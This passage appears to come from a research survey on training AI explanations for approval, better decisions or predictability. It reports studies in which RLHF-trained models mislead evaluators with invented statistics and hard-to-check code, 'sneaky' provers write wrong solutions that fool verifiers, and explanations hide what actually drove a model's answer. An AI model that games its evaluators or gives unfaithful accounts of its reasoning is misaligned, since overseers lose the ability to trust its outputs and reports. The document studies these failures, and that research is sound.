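Suppose the system replaces its explanations with a green light when its answer is right and a red light when it is wrong. If recipients accept 90% of the green answers and 30% of the red ones, decision accuracy is 0.86. This matches the highest accuracy that sound arguments or faithful disclosure can reach in this model, although a light gives no reasons and does not describe the system's computation.

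A language model can give a similar signal through its tone. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another model, acting as the listener, decided whether to accept each response. They removed the answer from each response first, so the listener had to judge mainly by how confident the response sounded. They then trained models to prefer responses that led the listener to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

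People judging the responses accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The model had learned to hedge when it was uncertain, and to sound authoritative or add detail when it was right. Its hedging may have accurately reflected its uncertainty, but it did not describe how the model reached the answer.

### What the system knows about its errors

To be convincing only when it is right, a system needs some information about when it is right. Suppose it can flag a share *d* of its wrong answers, but also flags a share *m* of its right answers by mistake. It gives flagged answers an unconvincing explanation and all others a convincing one. Then

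decision accuracy = 0.74 + 0.12*d* − 0.48*m*

acceptance = 0.90 − 0.12*d* − 0.48*m*

Flagging always lowers acceptance. It raises decision accuracy only if the system flags wrong answers at more than four times the rate it flags right ones, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A system that flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones raises decision accuracy to 0.764. If it flags 20% of its right answers instead, decision accuracy falls to 0.716. A system with no information about its errors flags right and wrong answers equally often, so a decision reward and an approval reward both favour flagging none and giving a convincing explanation every time.

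An unconvincing explanation earns a higher decision reward only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. On yes/no questions, a system that has accurate probabilities and always gives the more likely answer can never pick out a group of its own answers that are mostly wrong, because it would have given the opposite answer in those cases. A decision reward that treats all mistakes equally would then favour a convincing explanation every time. When a question has many possible answers, the most likely one may have only a 30% chance of being right, so an unconvincing explanation can earn a higher reward.

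The result also changes if some mistakes are worse than others. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, an unconvincing explanation gets a higher expected reward whenever the answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use a similar preference and rank accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome.

Language models do have some information about their errors, but it is far from perfect. *ConfTuner* notes that they often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* uses reinforcement learning to make models state their confidence more accurately. It uses a logarithmic score, which in its basic form is log *c* if the answer is right and log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong, where *c* is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is *r*, the average score is

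*r* log *c* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *c*)

This reward is highest when *c* equals *r*, so overstating or understating the model's confidence lowers it. It trains the signal directly, without requiring an explanation.

### When the system can change its answer

The four-way comparison also assumes that the system commits to its answer before explaining it. This is realistic for a predict-then-explain system, or when one model defends another's answer. But a system that can detect that its answer to a yes/no question is wrong could give the other answer instead. If the X-ray system corrected all 200 wrong answers and explained every answer convincingly, decision accuracy and acceptance would both be 0.90.

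A decision reward favours this correction, since none of the original ways of explaining scored above 0.86. If recipients find arguments for wrong answers just as convincing, an approval reward does not favour the correction, because acceptance was already 0.90.

An approval reward favours the right answer if recipients can spot gaps. A right answer with a sound argument earns 0.90 on average, and a wrong answer earns 0.90 − 0.60*s*, so the difference is 0.30 at *s* = 0.5. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring this kind of difference by comparing how far an AI persuades a judge when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one. It treats the difference as the AI's incentive to be truthful.

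Training often changes answers and explanations together. The models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained became more likely to answer "I don't know", and gave more truthful responses to a separate set of questions about common misconceptions. When both change, better decisions may come partly from better answers, so they are not clear evidence that the explanations improved.

### What an ideal reasoner would learn

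The recipients in the invented model never learn from experience. If they noticed that explanations were convincing only when the system was right, they could decide correctly every time by accepting the answers with convincing explanations and rejecting the rest. With faithful disclosure at *q* = 0.5, they could learn that answers based on the ward code are still right two-thirds of the time. Accepting those answers would raise decision accuracy from 0.62 to 0.80.

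Guo and colleagues consider the extreme case of an ideal reasoner, who knows how every possible input relates to the outcome and always takes the best action. They prove that if this reasoner already has the whole input and the system's answer, an explanation computed from those two things is worthless for the decision. The argument has three steps:

1. The explanation follows from the input and the answer by a fixed procedure, so it contains no information that they lack.
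2. Reading it therefore leaves the reasoner's probabilities unchanged.
3. With the same probabilities, the reasoner takes the same action and gets the same expected utility.

For the same reason, an ideal reasoner who already has everything the system used to compute the answer gains nothing from the answer itself. Suppose a doctor has seen the clouded lung and correctly raised the probability of pneumonia from 20% to 67%. If an explanation then points out the clouding, the doctor should keep the probability at 67%.

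The result limits the decision reward, since no recipient with the same information can do better on average than the ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues estimated this limit for a decision about whether to order an invasive test, using chest X-rays and other patient data. The ideal reasoner's average utility was about 0.12 higher than that of someone making the best single choice for all patients, an improvement of roughly a quarter. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar upper bound, which holds however people make their decisions.

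Real people fall short of the ceiling, so an explanation can help by saving them work. A doctor could examine every part of an X-ray, and a person could try every route through a maze, but a heat map or a highlighted path shows them where to look. An explanation may also help people who have the right information but use it badly, by showing them when to give the AI's answer more weight than their own. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI's record cannot use such hints. Guo and colleagues point out that this person would need to be told directly how likely the answer is to be right.

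An explanation may save people little work if they have already done most of it themselves. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, with or without explanations. The explanations added little to what people had already worked out from the reviews, and changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

The proof does not cover recipients who lack part of the input. If the system has read an old X-ray that the doctor has not seen, an explanation that mentions the X-ray can change even an ideal doctor's mind. Explanations can also show whether two opinions rest on the same evidence. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models experts who hold overlapping information and finds that their reasons help others tell which information is new. Suppose two colleagues each tell a doctor that they saw a sign eight times as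 common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the signs are independent, the probability of pneumonia rises from 20% to 94%. If both colleagues saw the same clouded area, it should rise only to 67%. The doctor needs both colleagues' reasons to tell these situations apart.

Despite this result, explanations can still help with decisions about the system itself. In the formula for the decision reward, *y* can be a fact about the model instead of a fact about a patient. Guo and colleagues tested this by training two versions of a small language model, only one of them on toxic comments. A larger model, standing in for a human auditor, was given a prompt and a response and had to judge which version had written the response. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points when it was also given descriptions of the five most important patterns in that version's internal activations,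 but a description of only one pattern made no difference. A prediction reward changes the formula in a similar way, replacing *y* with the model's own output.

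## Experiments that rewarded explanations for approval or better decisions

Examples with invented numbers can show which explanations a reward favors, but not what a model will learn from it. Several groups have trained language models with these kinds of rewards and then tested the models' explanations on people.

### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

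For the questions, a second model that imitated human judgement provided the reward. One version of this model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. Another was trained on people's assessments of arguments about similar passages. For programming, Wen and colleagues first studied how people check programs. These people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of an average of 34 official tests.

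After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
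| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so people accepted more wrong outputs on the same problems.

On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model's programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. Training therefore made the outputs more plausible without making them sounder. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more right answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

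Much of this may be due to the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

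Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training on general preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from the full passages. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain in the other two settings, but they found that the code for the programming setting had also cut off about a third of the problems.

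The critique weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary training, but the two results are consistent. When the passages were cut, the model could not find the right answer and the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so only a convincing argument could earn reward. With the full passages, correct answers also earned reward. The calculation with four ways of explaining predicts this for an approval reward when recipients can spot gaps in an argument.

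### Training for checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make bad arguments less likely to win approval. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school mathematics problems. A verifier, typically trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, scored the solutions. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
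2. Train the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover should write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong ones that it scores highly.

The next verifier was then trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick rarely worked again. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it was multiplying Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and doing the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

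The reward depended on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for other solutions to the same problem. If *v* was positive, the prover earned *v* for a solution that suited its role (a correct one, for the helpful prover) and −*v* for one that did not. If *v* was zero or negative, it earned −1. A helpful prover would therefore get −0.3 for a wrong solution that scored 0.3 above average, but −1 for a correct solution that scored below average. Kirchner and colleagues found that putting convincingness ahead of correctness in this way worked better in practice than the reverse.

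To test whether people benefited, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had at most 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they were as good at judging these as at judging solutions from the untrained model, which solved fewer problems.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only for right answers made it better at solving problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions. Training the model to write solutions that were easy to check improved its problem-solving about half as much, and Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a "legibility tax".

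Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is in effect a reward for a model's approval. In each round, the prover eventually learned to get high scores with mostly wrong answers. Retraining the verifier on these answers made it harder to fool, but a pilot study with ten people found no significant improvement in how well they judged the solutions. The researchers warn that the pilot had design flaws.

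The full method made it easier for people to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It probably also made solutions sounder, but the reward was not based on checking individual steps. A solution with a right answer but a false step could get as high a reward as a flawless one if the verifier missed the mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution, from explainability, which gives an account of the model's reasoning. They note that a solution can have either without the other. They were not aiming for faithfulness, and they suggest that one model could solve the problem while another turns its work into a readable proof.

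In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used a solver to answer problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The solver, trained only for right answers, scored 57.0% on a set of grade-school problems, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. In their version of the original method, where one model does both jobs, accuracy was 22.3%. They acknowledge that this model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

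Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. By that definition, Wick and Thompson's REX, which built a new argument for an expert system's conclusion, was also faithful. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is unclear whether the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

### Steering people towards a chosen decision

A reward can also depend directly on the decisions people are predicted to make. Li and Yin adjusted feature scores until a small network predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. The networks learned from data on 272 people and predicted decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy, depending on the task.

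The researchers made people's decisions less fair by changing only the target. In the income task, the new target was "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not" for every white one. The same method can therefore produce explanations that improve decisions or corrupt them.

### Learning from 21,263 human decisions

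Shu and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models by training one to write hints that would help people tell whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They did not want to reward explanations for being liked, partly because Buçinca and colleagues had found that people's preferences did not predict how well they performed.

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary. Every hint was a list of two to six points beginning "Look for", often with a quotation from the text. The researchers did not allow hints to include a verdict because they worried that people would defer to it instead of examining the text.

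Three leading models wrote the first hints. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers used these hints to make 21,263 decisions about whether 2,712 texts were written by humans or AI. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, recognising 61.2% of the human texts but 41.2% of the AI texts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to build a simulator that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" after reading a given text and hint. It correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions about new texts, close to the estimated maximum of about 73% for any predictor using only the text and the hint. A version given only the text predicted 60.8%, so the hints clearly affected people's decisions.

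They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on other texts. If *q* is the simulated probability that a person decides correctly, the main part of the reward is

*r* = max(1 + log *q*, −5)

A hint earned a reward of 0.89 if it gave people a 90% chance of being right, 0.31 if the chance was 50%, and −1.30 if it was 10%. Smaller penalties discouraged long hints and large changes from the original model. The reward depended on the true label, but the model saw only the text and had to infer who had written it.

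*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* used a similar logarithmic reward. However, its texts could list possible answers with their probabilities, which the simulated reader could extract, whereas Qwen had to influence people without giving a verdict.

In the final test, 693 people made 7,455 decisions about 678 new texts. Shu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to hints from one of four versions of Qwen:

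- **Human decisions:** the model trained with the simulator of people.
- **Simulated decisions:** the same method, but with a simulator that had learned from 21,263 decisions by Qwen playing the part of a participant.
- **Preferences:** a model trained on Qwen's choices of the better hint in each pair.
- **Own verdict:** a model that wrote a hint followed by a verdict, and earned a reward if the verdict was right.

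The accuracy figures below are estimates that adjust for differences between people and between texts.

| Training | People | Overall accuracy | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Own verdict | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The human-decision group's accuracy (95% confidence interval 60.4% to 66.8%) was higher than every other group's, by a statistically significant margin. Its hints helped people distinguish human from AI texts, rather than just making them answer "AI" more often. People given these hints called 66.6% of human texts and 39.3% of AI texts human. People given preference-trained hints could hardly tell the two apart, calling 57.6% of human texts and 55.7% of AI texts human.

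The simulated decisions were a poor substitute for real ones, perhaps because Qwen was too good at the task. It was right 76.4% of the time when simulating a participant. If it could often recognise AI writing regardless of the hint, its decisions would be weak evidence of which hints help people who cannot.

Nobody in the final test judged texts without a hint, so the experiment cannot show whether the best hints are better than none. The other groups may also be a low baseline. In the first phase, people given hints from leading models scored below 50% on AI texts, worse than chance. If people do better than that without hints, some of the 63.7% comes from removing misleading hints.

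### Evidence or a disguised verdict?

A hint can reveal a verdict through its wording. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". Shu and colleagues point out that a hint could accurately describe this phrase as neatly balanced, which suggests an AI, or as informal, which suggests a person. The reader learns something from which description the model used, even if the phrase itself doesn't help them tell whether an AI wrote the post.

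The sample hints show the same pattern. In an AI-written post, a student asks for help building a computer processor and mentions that their scholarship depends on their grades. The model trained on human decisions described this as an "emotionally calibrated" appeal, while the preference-trained model presented it as a specific personal detail. The preference training was strongly biased in this direction. When Qwen chose between hints for AI texts, more than four-fifths of the hints it chose emphasised features that people associate with human writing.

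Some hints do contain evidence. The model trained on human decisions quoted a slip in one real post, "and there any business related certifications", as an example of imperfect wording. A reader can find the slip in the post, and it is a good reason to suspect a human author. But the model trained on its own verdicts pointed out the same slip. The advantage of training on human decisions was also larger for AI texts (12 to 16 percentage points) than for human texts (5 to 9). In the samples, the hints' wording differs most for AI texts.

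A rough calculation shows how far wording could go. In the first phase, people judging AI texts were right 65.3% of the time when the hint emphasised features associated with AI, and 37.3% when it emphasised human ones. Suppose that these rates also held in the final test, and that a share *k* of the hints for AI texts leaned towards AI. Accuracy on those texts would be

0.653*k* + 0.373(1 − *k*)

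This equals the observed 60.7% when *k* is about 0.84. Qwen could plausibly be that reliable, since the version trained on its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time on test texts. So wording that leaned toward the correct verdict could explain the whole result on AI texts, even if readers learned nothing from the features.

That does not show that it did, because the first-phase figures are correlations, and the texts that attracted AI-leaning hints may have been easier to recognise. A hint that leans towards AI, such as "neatly balanced", may also point to a feature that really is more common in AI writing, which would make it evidence as well as a signal. Testing this would require counting how often balanced phrases occur in each kind of text, and Shu and colleagues do not report such a count. They checked whether the hints' vocabulary suited the true label, but not whether the features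 the hints named were good evidence for it.

Their existing data could settle part of the question. All four groups judged the same 678 texts, so one could compare people who saw the same text with hints that leaned in different directions. This would rule out differences in difficulty between texts, but it would not separate the features from the wording. Other experiments could:

- Show people the descriptions without the text or any quotations. If they still guess correctly, the wording is giving the verdict away.
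- Show them the text with the quoted phrases marked but not described. If accuracy stays high, the phrases are useful evidence.
- Take the hints away after some practice. If people have learned to recognise AI writing, part of the improvement should remain.
- Give another group the model's verdict and nothing else. If they do just as well, there is little reason to think that the hints add anything beyond the verdict.

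Shu and colleagues criticise Li and Yin's method for steering people towards a chosen response without improving their understanding of the task. Shu and colleagues' own reward has no term for understanding either. It rises with the probability of the correct response, so replacing the correct label with another target would produce hints that push people towards that target.

The paper and its appendices contain no measure of faithfulness. They report how well the simulator predicts people and how the hints are worded, but not whether the hints describe anything that Qwen used to recognise AI writing. Most of the models wrote only advice about what to look for, so there is no verdict to compare their hints with.

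The model trained on its own verdicts is the exception. People who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time, although its verdicts were much more accurate. For the student's post, its hints listed hesitation, informal contractions and personal stakes, which all suggest a human author. If it still labelled the post as AI-written, the hints probably left out whatever determined the verdict. Researchers could test this by deleting the quoted phrases and asking for a new verdict, as in the erasure tests for highlights.

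## Experiments that rewarded explanations for making the model predictable

Someone who knew which phrases led Qwen to its verdict could predict its new verdict after a researcher deleted them. A prediction reward uses such predictions as a training signal. It rewards an explanation when recipients then correctly predict the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. Suppose the X-ray system reads a ward code and outputs "pneumonia" for a healthy patient. A prediction reward favours an explanation that makes the doctor expect this output, whereas a decision reward favours one that makes the doctor reject it.

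Rewarding explanations for making the model predictable looks like rewarding faithfulness, because the model gets no credit for seeming sensible when it isn't. In the earlier comparison of four ways to explain the same answers, a decision reward favoured hiding the ward code once the system relied on it in more than a quarter of its right answers, but a prediction reward favours disclosing the code in all of these cases.

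### The same input and altered inputs

Simulatability is how well a recipient can predict the model's outputs after reading its explanations. In the simplest test, the recipient sees an explanation and the X-ray it is about, then says what the system's output was. Both "The lower right lung is clouded" and "The output was pneumonia" would pass this test, even if the system had read only the ward code.

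A harder test uses altered inputs, known as counterfactuals. The recipient sees the X-ray, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for the same lungs with another ward's code. The output will change, as a recipient who knows about the ward code will expect, but one who believes the clouding explanation will predict "pneumonia" again.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

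### Early attempts

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained small language models on the first kind of test. One model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model, the simulator, predicted the answer from the question and the explanation. The explainer could succeed simply by stating its answer, so the reward subtracted whatever the explanation gave away by itself:

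*r* = α *p*(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − (1 − α) *p*(*ŷ* | *e*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's output, *x* the input and *e* the explanation. The first probability is the one the simulator gives to *ŷ* when it has both the input and the explanation, and the second is the one it gives from the explanation alone. The constant α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5 and invented probabilities, three explanations of the output "pneumonia" would earn these rewards:

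| Explanation | Probability with the X-ray | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The output is pneumonia." | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "The lower right lung is clouded." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| "The system went by the ward code in the margin." | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.225 |

The last explanation earns the most because it reveals nothing until the recipient looks up the code on the X-ray. But the second would earn just as little even if the system had examined the lungs. Good evidence for a conclusion tends to suggest that conclusion, so the penalty works against sound explanations. Hase and colleagues do not regard giving the answer away as a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people gave the answer away about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other.

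The training had little success. With one training algorithm, only one of four changes in the simulatability score was statistically significant, and in that case the explanations still hurt the simulator's predictions on balance. The other, a form of reinforcement learning, was unstable. The researchers also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away, which the reward penalised.

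In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) withheld the explanations during the test so that they could not give away the answers. They compare this to a university applicant who studies past applications, the committee's decisions and its reasons, then predicts decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" would not help the applicant make these predictions. In their experiments, a "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher" model from the teacher's outputs and highlights, and the researchers measured how often the two agreed on new texts.

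They tested this against a code that deliberately revealed the teacher's answer by highlighting the first words of a film review if the teacher called it positive and the next words if it called it negative. Anyone who saw these highlights during the test could predict every output, but the student gained nothing from them. After 2,000 examples, one student agreed with the teacher 92.6% of the time without explanations, 88.3% with the coded highlights and 95.2% with highlights taken from the teacher's attention weights.

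An explanation that listed all the teacher's parameters would let a student copy the teacher perfectly, but no person could use it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only forms of explanation that people can read.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this test into a training method with two alternating steps:

1. Train the student to match the teacher's outputs and highlights.
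2. Adjust how the teacher produces highlights so that the student imitates it better on new inputs, where the student sees no highlights.

With 1,000 film reviews, the student's agreement with the teacher rose from 83.4% without explanations to 92.6%. On images, the gain was only one or two percentage points. Fernandes and colleagues say they avoided training the explainer to help a recipient who sees the explanation during the test because, when Treviso and Martins (2020) did this, the explainer sometimes learned Trojan explanations. These were trivial codes, such as selecting only punctuation marks or only words like "the" and "of".

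On film reviews, the new highlights also matched human highlights better than the standard methods' highlights did, although the training used no human highlights. The teacher's accuracy offers a simpler explanation for this than the idea that predictability leads to plausibility. The teacher classified 91% of the reviews correctly, so highlights that taught the student to recognise a positive review would also teach it to imitate the teacher. The method could choose only how much weight to give each of the teacher's attention mechanisms, which left little room for the highlights to become a code.

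### Do language models' explanations predict what they do?

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to related questions. The same two models generated the questions, and people predicted an answer only when the explanation implied one. On yes/no questions, about 80% of these predictions were right. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

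Chen and colleagues also had people rate the plausibility of each explanation. Among explanations of the same question, plausibility correlated at only 0.012 with how often predictions based on them were right. Noisy ratings cannot explain this, since different people's ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training for human approval may not make models more predictable, and suggest training on the accuracy of simulated predictions instead.

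An accuracy of 80% does not show that the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the difference. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answered one case and explained its answer, and five other models predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

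gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because the explanations removed 0.06 of the 0.20 error rate. Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, with gains between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle.

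Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain in predictability, which had been between 30% and 36%, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model with no access to the first one's computation. Such a model's explanation can still correctly identify what the first model relied on if both rely on the usual evidence. The remaining tenth is better evidence of self-knowledge, and it appeared in all five families of models.

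Explanations may help people predict a model's behavior much less than they help language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations made the 28 participants far more confident but only two percentage points more accurate. Their accuracy rose most, by six points, when the second question included extra background facts, and fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written that question. Two language models doing a similar task gained about 15 and 31 points, though the comparison is rough because the models read explanations from three systems and the people read only GPT-4's. A developer who trains on a simulator's predictions could get a large improvement that barely helps people.

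The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, and that other explanations led people away from a correct first guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, then wrongly predicted how the model would answer a question about police officers.

### Predicting without the explanation

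A simulator can also predict well by doing the model's task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of a text classifier's outputs, with explanations, and asked them to predict its outputs on new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

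Adding explanations made only a small difference. In one test, the simulators had to predict whether the classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty". The simulators' average score was the same with both methods.

Hiding the names of the classes, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1", prevents this shortcut but creates another. The explanations that scored best only revealed which name belonged to which number. They beat every real explanation method while giving no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations, and the effect was clearer on harder tasks. But training that rewarded explanations for their scores on such a test would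 mostly reinforce revealing the class names.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, checked whether explanations that help a simulator also help a student. They used three small models and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to the second question after reading an explanation of that model's answer to the first.

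| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Most influential word | About 0 |

The researchers then trained smaller student models on the same explanations and, as Pruthi and colleagues had done, tested the students without explanations. Only chains of thought consistently helped. The highlighted sentences and words had helped the simulator, but those gains did not carry over to the students. The comparison covers only three models, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but a sentence that helps a simulator with one question does not necessarily help a student learn how the model behaves.

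Most of the benefit from chains of thought also seems to come from what they reveal about the passage rather than about the model. Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points, and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18 points.

One remedy is to test explanations on models whose behaviour is hard to predict from knowledge of the task alone. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three players of a survival game, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model explained a player's move. Another model derived predictions from the explanation and tested them by editing the game and rerunning the player. Without special precautions, only 14% of the predictions were right, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency.

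Kim and colleagues raised this to 46% without training the explainer. Before giving an explanation, their system split it into claims and tested the doubtful ones on the player. To test a claim that the player had made a pickaxe to collect iron, the system could remove the iron and check whether the player still made one. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests left accuracy at 18%. The tests depend on what each explanation claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests.

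### Training language models to be predictable

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models of up to 235 billion parameters on a prediction reward. One version used planted hints, such as a professor's opinion, on questions with two options:

1. The model answers the question with the hint, writing a chain of thought, and again without it.
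2. A simulator reads the first answer and chain of thought and predicts the answer without the hint.
3. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful chains of thought more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. If it detects 90% of the influenced answers and correctly identifies 40% of the uninfluenced ones, the score is 0.6. A model that always said the hint influenced its answer would score 0, because the simulator would identify none of the uninfluenced answers correctly.

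Training raised this score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 35 percentage points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Telling the model how the test worked helped less. Rewriting was also five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. This fits Clay and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes. If a model rarely admits to using a hint, there are few admissions to reward.

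The second version replaced hints with a wide range of related questions. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator could not succeed by giving its own answer. Training improved predictions by only 2 points. Training with hints in favour of an option also did not carry over to hints against one. The models may have learned mainly when to add a particular kind of admission, rather than a general habit of describing what influenced them.

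Training can make a model's explanation match its behaviour by changing either the rule the model states or the way it behaves, and Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. In their example, a small Llama model said it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

The researchers first changed the explanations in a setting where a formula could score them. A model learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads, and then had to state those chances. The reward was a logarithmic score like the one in *Rewarding Doubt*, so it was highest when the stated chance equalled the share of heads in the model's own flips. The researchers rewarded the model in this way for 40 coins whose chances it had never seen stated. On ten other coins, the match between its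 statements and its own flips then improved from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had learned the true chances of the other 90 coins scored 0.62. The reward thus improved the model's reports about coins it had not been rewarded on, which is stronger evidence of self-description than learning to mention a hint.

In the other setting, the model stated rules for handling sensitive requests, and a jury of copies of the model judged whether its responses followed them. Training the explanations raised another model's accuracy in predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behaviour instead of the explanations reduced failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests.

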